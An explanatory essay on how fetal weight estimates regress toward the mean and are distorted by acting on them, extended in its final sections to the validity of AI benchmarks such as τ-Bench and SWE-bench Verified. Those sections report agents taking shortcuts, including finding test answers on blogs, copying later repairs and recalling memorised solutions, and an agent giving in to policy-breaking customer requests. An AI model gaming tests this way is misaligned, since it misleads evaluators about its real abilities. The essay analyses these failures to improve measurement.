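Nobody knows before the birth which row of the German table a baby belongs to. Parents and doctors have only the estimate, so they need to know how much babies with that estimate weigh at birth.

Dittkrist and colleagues did not publish their results sorted that way, but their figures allow an approximation. If each baby is assigned the middle weight of its band, the average estimate rises by about 0.70 g for each extra gram of birth weight. The standard deviation is about 485 g for the birth weights and about 315 g for the errors. The variance of the estimates is then 315² + (2 × 0.70 − 1) × 485², which gives a standard deviation of 440 g. The correlation between birth weight and estimate is r = 0.70 × 485 / 440, or 0.77, so the average birth weight rises by 0.77 × 485 / 440, or about 0.85 g, for each extra gram of estimate.

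The smaller study by Stubert and colleagues provides a check, because they published their fitted line, estimate = 0.722 × birth weight + 866. With their correlation of 0.778, the same arithmetic shows that birth weight rises by about 0.84 g per gram of estimate. In both studies the estimates are right on average for babies of about 3,100 g. That is well below the average birth weight, because both sets of scans were about 100 g too low overall.

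The next table applies the approximation to the German births. The last column shows what would have happened if the doctors had added 100 g to every estimate to remove the general underestimate.

| Weight (g) | Average estimate for babies with this birth weight | Average birth weight for babies with this estimate | The same, after adding 100 g to every estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,690 | 2,730 | 2,640 |
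| 3,000 | 3,040 | 3,150 | 3,070 |
| 3,500 | 3,390 | 3,580 | 3,490 |
| 4,000 | 3,740 | 4,000 | 3,920 |
| 4,500 | 4,090 | 4,430 | 4,340 |

Babies who weigh 4,500 g at birth have an average estimate of about 4,090 g, while in the same scans, babies estimated at 4,500 g weigh about 4,430 g on average.

The two are easy to confuse. Dittkrist and colleagues offer their table to help plan deliveries, and a doctor with an estimate of 4,500 g might look up the bottom row, see an underestimate of 12.4 percent and correct for it. The corrected figure would be about 5,140 g, which is above CRICO's 5,000 g threshold for considering a planned caesarean for a woman without diabetes. But the best guess from the same data is about 4,430 g.

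High estimates were only a little too high in Germany because the general underestimate offset most of the effect. The effect was much clearer in Calgary, where researchers selected women by their estimates. MDedge's *Ultrasound at Term Overestimates Macrosomia* (macrosomia means a very heavy baby) reports on 235 women whose scan in the two weeks before delivery gave an estimate of at least 4,500 g. The median estimate was 4,693 g, 325 g above the median birth weight of 4,368 g. Only 88 babies (37 percent) weighed 4,500 g or more. The 325 g gap is larger than expected from the German slope, even without the general underestimate, so the Calgary scans probably also had more scatter or were too high overall.

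*The Impact on Birth Outcomes of Sonographic Fetal Weight Estimation* (2024), which started from the births, found the opposite. Of the 854 babies who weighed at least 4,000 g, only 9.2 percent had had an estimate that high. That figure probably exaggerates how often ultrasound misses large babies, because the study included only women who attempted a vaginal birth, and some women with high estimates would have had a planned caesarean instead.

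Someone could change the formula so that its estimates for heavy babies were right on average, but the estimates would be less accurate overall. *Rejoinder* (Gelman, 2008) illustrates this by predicting daughters' heights from their mothers'. If the correlation is 0.5, the daughters of women 10 cm above average are about 5 cm above average. But a formula that is unbiased for daughters of every true height has to guess that these daughters are 20 cm above average.

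For the German scans, the equivalent step would be to divide each estimate's distance from the average by 0.70. The mean error at each birth weight would then be close to zero, apart from some curvature at the ends. But a doctor who has to act on the estimate would be worse off, because the scatter of the errors would grow from about 315 g to 400 g, and babies with an estimate of 4,500 g would weigh only about 4,075 g on average.

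### How much of it is a real fault

Estimates from an ideally calibrated formula with the same correlation would rise by only 0.60 g per gram of birth weight, less than the 0.70 g in the German data. The babies in the heaviest band probably averaged about 4,680 g, and such a formula would underestimate their weight by 10 to 11 percent. The general underestimate of 100 g adds another 2 percentage points. Together these account for the whole 12.4 percent error, so its size alone does not show that the formula is faulty for heavy babies.

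The best evidence for this explanation comes from a study in Haifa, *Evaluation of sonographic and clinical measures in early versus late third trimester* (Regev-Sadeh, Assaf and colleagues, 2024). It used 3,549 pregnancies, each scanned at around 32 and 39 weeks, and projected both weight estimates forward to the day of birth. If regression toward the mean causes the pattern, the pattern should be stronger in estimates from the less precise early scan, and it was.

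| Estimate | Random error (%) | Mean error, small babies (%) | Mean error, large babies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan at around 32 weeks | 11.7 | +18.4 | −6.7 |
| Scan at around 39 weeks | 8.5 | +10.4 | −3.7 |
| Doctor's hands, late pregnancy | 8.9 | +11.6 | −5.1 |

Small and large mean the lightest and heaviest tenth at birth, by a local chart. The last row covers 928 women whose doctors also judged the baby's weight by feeling the mother's abdomen. That method uses no formula or calipers but produced nearly the same pattern, though some of the doctors may have known the result of the earlier scan. The Haifa estimates were less accurate for small babies than for large ones because they were too high overall, by about 2.5 percent for the later scan.

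The pattern also appears without ultrasound. Kehl, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *What are the limits of accuracy in fetal weight estimation*, fitted their formulas to direct measurements of newborns. Stubert and colleagues point out that these formulas still overestimated the weight of light babies and underestimated the weight of heavy ones.

The straight-line account fits the German table less well at the ends. With a slope of 0.70, it predicts the mean error to within two percentage points in every band from 2,500 to 4,499 g. For babies under 2,500 g, it predicts an overestimate of about 10 percent, twice the doctors' actual 5.1 percent. For the heaviest band, it predicts an underestimate of 10 percent, but the actual figure was 12.4 percent. Both predictions depend on a guess at the average weight in the band, but no plausible guess would bring the first one down to 5.1 percent.

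Perhaps some of the lightest babies at term are growth-restricted rather than at the low end of the normal range. The scan can pick up their thin abdomens, so their estimates would be lower than the line predicts. For the heaviest babies, the extra two points or so could be real bias, which has several possible causes.

One reason is a shortage of very heavy babies in the data behind the formula. If Hadlock's 276 fetuses had been distributed like the German births, only about five would have weighed 4,500 g or more, too few to show whether the relation between girth and weight changes at that size. Dittkrist and colleagues mention a separate formula for estimates above 4,000 g, which also uses the mother's weight and puts more estimates within 10 percent of the birth weight. Such results can mislead if researchers test the formula on babies picked for their high birth weight. Almost any formula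 that adds a few hundred grams will look better than Hadlock's on those babies, but a doctor has to choose the formula before anyone knows the birth weight.

The edge of the abdomen is also harder to trace in a large fetus. With Hadlock's three-measure formula, measuring the girth half a centimetre too small lowers the estimate by about 2 percent, which would be enough to explain the extra error in the top band. Skill seems to matter more for these babies. Among newborns above 4,000 g in the cohort of Stubert and colleagues, 73 percent of specialists' estimates were within 10 percent of the birth weight, compared with 45 percent of trainees' estimates, a much wider gap than for babies in general. A calibrated formula would somewhat underestimate these babies' weights whoever did the scan, but that would not explain the gap between specialists and trainees.

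Body fat contributes to the errors largely through regression toward the mean, though it is often given as a separate cause. Of two fetuses with the same measurements, the fatter one will be heavier at birth, so its estimate will look too low. Measuring the soft tissue should therefore weaken the pattern. In *Prospective validation of fetal weight estimation using fractional limb volume*, a formula that included the volume of part of the thigh reduced the scatter from 8.4 to 6.6 percent. If birth weights varied as they did in Germany and both formulas were calibrated, the average shortfall for a baby 1,000 g above the mean would drop from about 360 g to 220 g.

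Diabetes tends to make the fetus fatter, so it gives a rough test of whether fat causes additional errors. Dittkrist and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between women with and without gestational diabetes. Estimates were worse for the 126 women who had diabetes before pregnancy, with 61 percent falling within 10 percent of the birth weight. But 27 percent of those women had babies over 4,000 g, and after adjusting for the baby's size and other factors, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of diabetes.

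The last possible cause is the operator. While a sonographer adjusts the calipers on a measurement, the machine displays the stage of pregnancy it corresponds to, and the sonographer usually knows what that stage should be. Drukker, Droste and colleagues (2020), in *Expected-value bias in routine third-trimester growth scans*, tracked the eyes of 16 operators during 272 scans. The operators looked at this display before saving 91 percent of their 1,409 measurements. They moved 48 percent of the measurements toward the expected value and 20 percent away from it. On average, the measurements ended up two to three days of growth closer to the expected value. Near term, a shift of that size in all three measurements would change the weight estimate by roughly 2 percent.

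Drukker and colleagues read this as bias, and noted that operators made larger adjustments when the first reading was further from the expected value. Regression toward the mean could produce the same result without any bias. A first reading far from the expected value is more likely than others to be wrong, so an operator who corrected it perfectly, without looking at the display, would also tend to move it closer to that value. The study had no comparison group of operators who could not see the display, so it shows an opportunity for bias in nearly every scan, but not how much of the adjustment was honest correction.

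The senior doctors' rechecks of extreme estimates at the German hospitals could also make errors larger for very small and very large babies than for average ones. A recheck would catch the error if the first doctor had wrongly estimated an average baby as very large. But a very large baby whose estimate fell in the normal range was not rechecked, so that error stayed in the data.

### What the clinic sees

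Doctors often reduce the estimate to a yes or no on whether the baby is large for gestational age, meaning heavier than 90 percent of babies at the same stage of pregnancy on a stated chart. *Accuracy of antenatal ultrasound in predicting large-for-gestational-age babies* (Ewington, Hugh and colleagues, 2024) examines how well this works in 26,527 pregnancies in the English West Midlands. The women had a scan between 35 and 38 weeks, most for reasons other than a suspected large baby, and gave birth an average of 20 days later.

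| | Large at birth | Not large at birth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan estimate above the 90th percentile | 1,459 | 2,097 | 3,556 |
| Scan estimate below it | 782 | 22,189 | 22,971 |
| Total | 2,241 | 24,286 | 26,527 |

The scans identified 65 percent of the large babies and wrongly flagged 8.6 percent of the others. Because there were almost eleven times as many others, only 1,459 of the 3,556 flagged babies, or 41 percent, really were large. This share is called the positive predictive value. Doctors face similar odds when they offer early induction for a suspected large baby, the policy that the Big Baby trial set out to test.

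The rarity of large babies explains only part of this result. If the estimates were calibrated, they would vary less than the true weights, so the scans would flag fewer babies than are large. More than half of the flagged babies would be large, because their average weight would match their average estimate, which is above the threshold. But in the West Midlands the scans flagged 13.4 percent of babies, and 8.4 percent were large at birth. The estimates above the threshold must therefore have been too high on average, at least by this chart. The chart adjusts for the mother's height, weight, ethnic origin and previous births, and three of the five researchers work at the institute that developed it.

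A more recent cohort had the opposite result. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Routine 3rd trimester ultrasound for large-for-gestational-age shows limited performance* (2026) reports on 21,743 pregnancies with a routine scan at 35 to 37 weeks. The scans detected only 35 percent of the large babies but wrongly flagged just 2.6 percent of the others. If one baby in ten was large, the scans would flag 35 large babies and 23 others in every 1,000. About 60 percent of the flags would be right, and 65 large babies would be missed.

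The scan gave false alarms more often when somebody already suspected a large baby. In the West Midlands, 912 women had their scan for that reason, and 32 percent of their babies were large at birth, nearly four times the share in the whole cohort. If the scan had distinguished large babies from others as well as it did in general, 78 percent of the babies it flagged as large would have been large. Ewington and colleagues counted 226 out of 449, or 50 percent. The false alarm rate was 36 percent, compared with 8.6 percent in the whole cohort, probably because many of the babies in this group who were not large were close to the threshold.

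## What happens to the outcome when people act on the estimate?

The doctors in the West Midlands saw the estimates before the births and could act on them. A doctor who sees a high estimate may bring the birth forward, and the baby then weighs less than it would have two weeks later. The birth weight doesn't show what would have happened if the doctor had waited, so it is harder to tell whether the estimate was right. Even if it was, that wouldn't show whether acting on it did any good.

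### The Big Baby trial

*Induction of labour versus standard care to prevent shoulder dystocia* (Gardosi, Ewington and colleagues, 2025) reports the Big Baby trial, the largest trial of acting on a high estimate. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers recruited 2,893 women at 106 British hospitals. Each woman had had a scan between 35 and 38 weeks that put the fetus above the 90th percentile on a chart adjusted for the mother, and none was taking drugs for diabetes. The researchers randomly assigned half of the women to an induction between 38 weeks and 38 weeks and 4 days. The other half got their hospital's standard care, but the researchers discouraged induction before 39 weeks and 4 days unless there was a medical reason. A panel that did not know the assignments read the delivery notes and decided whether shoulder dystocia had occurred.

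By the same chart, only 42 percent of babies in the induction group and 40 percent in the standard-care group were above the 90th percentile at birth. The West Midlands figure was 41 percent. About three in five women in this trial about large babies were therefore not carrying a large baby.

| Analysis | Shoulder dystocia after assignment to induction | Shoulder dystocia with standard care | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Induction babies were, on average |
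|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to treat: all women as assigned | 33 of 1,445 (2.3%) | 44 of 1,439 (3.1%) | 0.75 (0.51–1.09) | 6.0 days earlier, 164 g lighter |
| Per protocol: women who followed the plan | 27 of 1,180 (2.3%) | 40 of 1,074 (3.7%) | 0.62 (0.41–0.92) | 8.1 days earlier, 213 g lighter |

The researchers had hoped for a gap of 10.5 days and 300 g. The actual gap was much smaller, mainly because about a quarter of the standard-care women (355) had an induction, went into labour or gave birth by 38 weeks and 4 days, or had a planned caesarean. Gardosi and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that staff knew of an earlier trial in which early induction had helped and that the consent process had reminded everyone of what can go wrong with a large baby. The high estimate had probably already changed the care that the standard-care group received.

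The trial also stopped early. Shoulder dystocia was so uncommon in the standard-care group that the trial would have needed 12,884 women for a conclusive result. About ten women a week were joining at that point, so recruiting the rest would have taken about 19 years.

### What the two analyses can support

An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, whatever care the women later received, so any difference comes from the assignment or from chance. Here it measures the effect of booking an induction at 38 weeks in hospitals that would have delivered many of the women early anyway. The result is compatible with anything from a halving of the risk to a 9 percent increase, so a benefit is possible but not established.

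A woman deciding at 37 weeks would rather know how her own risk would change if she had the induction instead of waiting. The per-protocol analysis comes closer to answering that question because it leaves out women whose births did not follow the plan for their group. But random assignment then no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are alike.

Subtracting one row of the table from the other shows that only 4 of the 365 women left out of the standard-care group had shoulder dystocia. Excluding all 365 raises the group's rate from 3.1 to 3.7 percent. Doctors had induced 167 of these women between 38 weeks and 38 weeks and 4 days, while similar women in the induction group stayed in the analysis. Leaving the 167 out made standard care look safer than it was if doctors had picked the women they were most worried about, but made induction look better if they had picked women who were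 likely to have easy births.

The maternity charity AIMS, in its review of the trial, calls the per-protocol analysis cherry-picking. That seems unfair, since Gardosi and colleagues state that they had specified the analysis in advance. AIMS also complains that nobody has published a check of whether the women left out differed from those included, which is a real weakness. It calculates that even if the per-protocol result is right, doctors would have to induce 71 women to prevent one case of shoulder dystocia.

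Other trials also suggest that early induction helps. In the earlier trial, led by Boulvain, induction made births 10.5 days earlier and babies 287 g lighter, and cut significant shoulder dystocia by about two-thirds. Gardosi and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit grows with the difference in birth weight between the groups. A 2026 review of the randomised trials, *Elective induction versus expectant management for suspected large-for-gestational-age fetuses*, gives a risk ratio of 0.52 for the trials other than Big Baby, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.07. Early induction probably prevents some cases, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

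Inducing labour did not harm mothers in the ways doctors had feared. In the Big Baby trial, 25.7 percent of women in the induction group had an emergency caesarean, compared with 28.8 percent of women given standard care, and slightly fewer of the induction group lost more than half a litre of blood. But more of them had second-degree tears, and they spent about half a day longer in hospital before the birth.

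### How acting on an estimate spoils the check

The trial also shows how an intervention can distort later checks of accuracy. Random assignment made the scans equally accurate in both groups, but 32.4 percent of the babies in the standard-care group weighed more than 4,000 g at birth, compared with 18.0 percent in the induction group. A researcher who counted every flagged baby under 4,000 g as a false alarm would conclude that the scans were much less accurate in the induction group.

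Judging each baby against others born at the same stage of pregnancy removes most of this distortion, which is why the shares above the 90th percentile were almost equal. But some may remain. Gardosi and colleagues warn that their false-alarm rate could be too high if the largest babies were delivered soonest after the scan, because a fast-growing baby born at 38 weeks might have crossed the 90th percentile by 40 weeks.

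There is no such correction when the outcome is shoulder dystocia, because prevented cases can't be counted. Suppose that scans flag 1,000 women whose risk is 6 percent, and that the risk for everyone else is 1 percent. Half of the flagged women have a planned caesarean, which rules out shoulder dystocia, and early induction cuts the risk for the other half by 40 percent. There are then 18 cases instead of 60, a rate of 1.8 percent. Someone who saw only the outcomes would think a high estimate meant slightly less than double the usual risk, when without intervention it meant six times.

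Researchers can avoid the problem by scanning women and concealing the results until after the birth. The Pregnancy Outcome Prediction study did this in Cambridge, and Sovio, Moraitis and colleagues used its data to study screening for large babies in *Universal versus selective ultrasonography to screen for large for gestational age infants*. All 3,866 women were having their first baby and had a research scan at around 36 weeks. Neither they nor their doctors learned the result. Women with a medical reason for a scan still got one, and their doctors saw that result. British guidelines did not recommend routine late scans, so concealing the research results did not deprive anyone of normal care.

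The concealed scans flagged 194 babies as large, and 67 of them (35 percent) were. The ordinary clinical scans flagged 96, and 47 of them (49 percent) were large. Sovio and colleagues think the clinical scans did better because the reason for ordering a scan is itself evidence about the baby. The study's results for small babies were similar. *Screening for fetal growth restriction with universal third trimester ultrasonography in nulliparous women* reports that 35 percent of babies flagged as small by the concealed scans were small at birth, compared with 50 percent of those flagged by the clinical scans.

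Studies that conceal the scan results from clinicians are the best guide to what a routine scan can predict when nobody acts on it, but few exist. *Universal third-trimester ultrasonic screening using fetal macrosomia* (Moraitis, Shreeve and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 41 studies of how well late scans predict large babies and their complications. Only three of them had concealed the results.

### Does a high estimate cause caesareans?

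Every woman in the Big Baby trial knew that her baby might be large. The trial therefore compares two responses to a high estimate and cannot show whether the women would have been better off without the estimate. Most of the evidence on that question comes from observational studies, which compare women whose estimates happened to differ.

*Sonographic diagnosis of the large for gestational age fetus at term* (1992) covers 406 women. Of those with a high estimate, 53 percent had a caesarean, compared with 32 percent of the others. Some of that difference is expected because large babies are harder to deliver, so the researchers also looked only at babies whose birth weight was normal. Among these, doctors diagnosed abnormal labour more often, and performed more planned caesareans, when the scan had wrongly suggested a large baby.

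A high estimate could make a caesarean more likely if a doctor who expects a large baby gives up on a slow labour sooner. A study of 241 first-time mothers who had a scan before doctors induced labour fits that explanation. The scan overestimated the baby's weight by more than 15 percent for 23 of the women, and eight of those 23 (35 percent) had a caesarean for stalled labour, compared with 13 percent of the other women. The babies' true size is unlikely to explain the difference, because large overestimates are most common among lighter babies, who should be easier to deliver. But the group of 23 is very small, and the odds ratio, adjusted for other factors, could be anywhere from 1.5 to 15.

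In the 2024 study of 854 large newborns, a high estimate was also associated with more caesareans, but not with better outcomes for the babies. The caesarean rate was 17.0 percent when the estimate was 3,800 g or more and 10.5 percent when it was lower. The association with caesareans remained after the researchers adjusted for actual birth weight, the mother's body mass index, diabetes and several other factors.

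These comparisons are open to confounding, because the groups may differ in something other than the estimate that affects the caesarean rate. Babies wrongly flagged as large are usually heavier than babies correctly judged normal, by about 370 g in three French hospitals. Papaccio, Fichera and colleagues (2021), in *Obstetric consequences of a false‐positive diagnosis of large‐for‐gestational‐age fetus*, compared two much better matched groups, in which the babies had almost the same median weight for their stage of pregnancy. Even so, 19 percent of the women with a wrongly flagged baby had a caesarean during labour, compared with 8.7 percent of those whose baby was correctly judged normal.

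Matching babies by birth weight is not enough to show that acting on the estimate changed the outcome, because the estimate also reflects other information, such as head size. Of two babies who weigh the same, the one with the larger head will tend to get the higher estimate. A large head might also slow the labour, even if nobody had seen the scan.

The Cambridge study suggests how strong the confounding can be. Among women whose concealed scan suggested a large baby, 41 percent had an emergency caesarean during labour, compared with 17 percent of the others. Nobody had told their doctors the result. Some doctors may have known from a clinical scan, but those scans had flagged only 96 women in the whole cohort. Even if all 96 were among the 194 flagged by the concealed scans, people acting on the clinical scans could explain the whole difference only if about two-thirds of the 96 had emergency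 caesareans. That seems implausible, so a large part of the association probably did not depend on anyone acting on an estimate.

The truly large babies cannot account for all of it either. If the 127 wrongly flagged babies had had the ordinary caesarean rate of 17 percent, the rate among the 67 large ones would have been about 86 percent. The wrongly flagged babies were therefore probably harder to deliver than other babies of normal size, which casts doubt on any study that treats the two groups as equivalent.

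*Screening for large-for-gestational-age neonates at term*, which studied the 21,743 routine scans, argues for a "labeling effect". After adjustment for characteristics of the mother and pregnancy, women whose baby was wrongly flagged as large were 25 percent more likely to have a caesarean during labour than women whose baby was correctly judged normal, though the lower end of the confidence interval was at no difference. They were also 28 percent more likely to have a complication, but caesareans during labour counted as complications, so this partly repeats the first finding. The babies' results were too imprecise to show either harm or benefit.

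In the same cohort, among babies who really were large, those the scan had missed were ill no more often than those it had detected, and their mothers had 26 percent fewer inductions and 30 percent fewer caesareans during labour. This result too may be partly due to confounding, since the scan is more likely to miss a baby who is only just above the threshold.

A high estimate probably leads to some extra caesareans, though fewer than the raw comparisons suggest. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to scan every woman and decide at random whose doctors see the result.

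### From weight to injury

Moraitis and colleagues measured how well a high estimate predicts a large baby at birth and how well it predicts shoulder dystocia. They used the likelihood ratio, the number by which a positive test result multiplies the odds of the condition. The ratio was 8.74 for a large baby and 2.12 for shoulder dystocia.

If one baby in ten is large, a likelihood ratio of 8.74 means that a high estimate raises a woman's chance of having a large baby from 10 to about 49 percent. If shoulder dystocia happens in 1 percent of births, a likelihood ratio of 2.12 raises her chance of it to about 2.1 percent. Only 22 percent of shoulder dystocia cases followed a high estimate.

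Better scans would not help much, because many babies of ordinary weight have shoulder dystocia too. Of the German babies, 12.6 percent weighed 4,000 g or more. If the risk is 1 percent below that weight and 7 percent above it, each group accounts for about half the cases. Gardosi and colleagues cite a similar figure of 48 percent for babies under 4,000 g.

The true link between the estimate and shoulder dystocia may be weaker still. Moraitis and colleagues point out that staff who expect a large baby may be quicker to use manoeuvres to free the shoulders, and more likely to record a delay as shoulder dystocia. Early intervention has the opposite effect because it prevents cases. Concealing the estimate from staff guards against both effects. The Cambridge study and a similar Irish one did this, and neither found a clear association.

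In Cambridge there were 62 cases, and the concealed scans had flagged only two of them. The rate was 1.0 percent among flagged babies and 1.6 percent among the others. Some flagged babies avoided the risk because they were born by emergency caesarean. Excluding caesareans during labour makes the rates nearly equal, at about 1.8 and 2.0 percent. With only two cases among flagged babies, the study cannot rule out a modest increase in their risk.

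Shoulder dystocia is itself only a loose proxy for injury. Of the 77 babies with shoulder dystocia across the two groups of the Big Baby trial, three had temporary nerve injuries and one died after being deprived of oxygen. Three other babies had nerve injuries without shoulder dystocia, including the only one who needed surgery. No baby in the trial broke a collarbone or an upper arm. A policy could therefore reduce shoulder dystocia without a measurable effect on lasting injury. *Optimal timing and mode of planned birth for term, large infants* summarizes the 2023 Cochrane review of induction trials, which found fewer fractures and less shoulder dystocia after induction but no clear effect on nerve injury.

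Fast growth may predict illness after birth better than large size does. Sovio and colleagues looked at 74 babies whom the concealed scans had flagged as large and whose abdomens had grown unusually fast since 20 weeks. Compared with babies who were not flagged, they were twice as likely to be ill after birth and 6.5 times as likely to be severely ill, though the second figure rests on only three babies. None of the 74 had shoulder dystocia, so something else must have caused the illness. Large babies who had grown at a normal rate had no detectable increase in illness.

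*Accelerated fetal growth velocity across the third trimester* (2021), another study that concealed the scan results, found more shoulder dystocia among fast-growing babies who were not large. The study was designed to examine slow growth, and this analysis was added afterwards, so the finding needs confirmation.

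## What do tests of an AI system before release stand in for, and has the link been checked?

Doctors can infer a fair amount about a baby's weight from a high ultrasound estimate, less about shoulder dystocia and very little about lasting injury. A test score for an AI system starts a similar chain of inferences. Evaluators use the score as a proxy for a capability, such as fixing faults in software, the capability as a proxy for what people will achieve with the system, and that as a proxy for the benefit or harm that follows. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of records of test runs for *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They describe nearly the same chain and give examples of each inference failing.

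If each stage in the chain depends only on the one before it, the correlation between the first and last stages is the product of the correlations in between. Three correlations of 0.8, each of which would look respectable in a published study, multiply to about 0.51, so the test score would account for only about a quarter of the variation in the final outcome.

### What could play the part of the scale

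No instrument measures an AI system's capability as directly as a scale measures a newborn's weight. Evaluators can come fairly close to a direct measurement in programming, where engineers can read a model's solution, judge whether it works, and set new tasks that the model cannot have seen. It is much less clear what evidence would settle whether a model is good at "reasoning".

What people achieve with a system is easier to observe, at least in principle. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines usefulness as the change a system makes in a person's ability to reach a goal. Uplift trials can measure this change, but they take much longer than running a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

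One of the 28 cases that Mondal and Bhardwaj collected is the Epic Sepsis model, an older program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's own checks, but in hospitals it missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of patients. Researchers could discover this because doctors eventually diagnose sepsis, which provides a criterion for checking the predictions. The 28 cases can't show how often good test results mislead, since they are not a random sample of AI systems in use.

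To check the last link, researchers would have to measure the harm itself. Serious harms are rare, may come long after release and are often hard to trace to one system. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. They add that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well current precautions work.

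Precautions also make a test hard to check, just as early induction makes it hard to check a prediction of shoulder dystocia. A developer who gets a worrying result may add safeguards, and if no harm follows, either the safeguards worked or the test was wrong. The Cambridge researchers avoided this problem by concealing scan results from doctors. A comparable study of a model that might help with weapons would mean releasing it without safeguards to half its users, which a developer could hardly do.

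For some risks, people do not agree on what to count. Two evaluators can watch the same model and disagree about whether it was biased or manipulative, or whether it should have refused a request. Obstetricians may disagree about whether to operate, but they agree on what the baby weighed at birth.

### Which way the errors go

A score can miss the capability for several reasons, and most of them push it in a predictable direction.

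| Source of error | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The model saw the test items in training | Too high |
| The model finds a shortcut to the answer | Too high |
| The marking accepts incomplete answers | Too high |
| The answer key is wrong, or the marking rejects correct answers | Too low |
| Poor prompts, missing tools or a small computing budget | Too low |
| The model refuses the task and the evaluator counts a failure | Too low |
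| The tasks differ from those in real use | Either way |
| Developers or users improve the system after release | Too low for the later system |

Evaluators call it under-elicitation when poor prompts or tools hide what a model can do. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which errors in using tools accounted for at least half of the failures, and others in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10 percent. Limits on money and time can also hide a model's abilities, because AI agents attempting cyberattacks keep doing better as evaluators let them generate more text.

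Successes that rely on shortcuts are more debatable. Some agents have found the answers to a security test on blogs, and others have copied a repair from the project's own later history. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is meant to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist, though finding an answer could also be seen as a skill that should count as a success.

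Unrepresentative tasks can make a model look better or worse than it is. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's score on it will overstate how well the model handles awkward ones. A set of unusually hard puzzles would understate how well it handles typical problems. Jo and Wilson point out that a benchmark normally words each question in only one of many possible ways.

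An AI model can improve after release, much as a fetus grows between the scan and the birth. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power on each answer. Developers and users can apply some of these techniques to an already tested model. Obstetricians can project a weight estimate forward because they know roughly how fast a fetus grows, but AI evaluators have no comparable way to predict how much a released model will improve.

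How a score is used determines which errors matter most. A company buying a programming assistant loses money if the score is too high. If the score helps decide whether a model needs safeguards, a score that is too low is the dangerous error.

Kirgis and colleagues measured one such error on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that broke the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking. On average, the 13 agents they studied succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8 percent of the tasks. The average was 40.0 percent on the sound tasks, so it was about 1.6 percent on the faulty ones.

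The search started from tasks that nearly every agent had failed. This is a good way to find marking that is too harsh, but it is less likely to catch lenient marking, which produces successes that attract less attention. Some of the remaining 25 tasks could still be too easy to pass.

Even the corrected score didn't show how often a model gives in when a customer pushes for an exception to the rules, which matters to an airline. The simulated customer does this in 13 of the valid tasks. In those tasks, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar overall scores.

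### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming. Its 500 tasks come from bugs that were reported and fixed in public software projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change fixes the bug without breaking anything else. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks from an older set. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) also linked the ability to do such tasks to one of the company's risk levels, so the scores were relevant to safety as well as to sales.

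In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks, even though engineers had already screened them once.

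In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required a detail that a correct solution did not need. The tests for one task required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description did not mention. For one task, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

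About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, are faulty. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, leaving very little room for real progress to raise it further.

Other evidence suggested that some scores were too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. Some of the 31 successes may have been lucky guesses, but together they account for 6.2 points on the 500-task test, slightly more than the six-month gain.

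To look for more signs that models had memorized the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions, in places word for word. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had done so in the clearest cases. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorization had added to any model's score.

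The scores therefore contained errors of unknown size in both directions. These errors might nearly cancel on average, as they did for the five invented babies at the start, without making any model's score accurate. They might also cancel less for one model than for another, since some models may have memorised more. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so OpenAI could not tell how many of the other 362 tasks had tests that accepted bad solutions.

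OpenAI had a commercial interest in retiring the coding benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that a contaminated test can make rivals look better, especially those with openly available models. But the tasks are public, so rivals can check the faults themselves, and OpenAI's own model was among those that had memorised answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later retracted that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Most of the faults would make a correct solution fail, but some tests covered so little that incomplete solutions could pass.

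About a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro had faults that should make good solutions fail, not counting tests that were too lenient. A model that failed all of those tasks could not have scored much above 77 percent, but the best score was 80.3 percent. Some models must have passed faulty tasks by guessing what the hidden tests required or through earlier exposure to it, although OpenAI had previously found much less memorisation on this benchmark than on the old one.

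In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published ranking should come with an audit trail. It would include the requirements that the tests assume but the task doesn't state, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

### How often benchmark designers check validity

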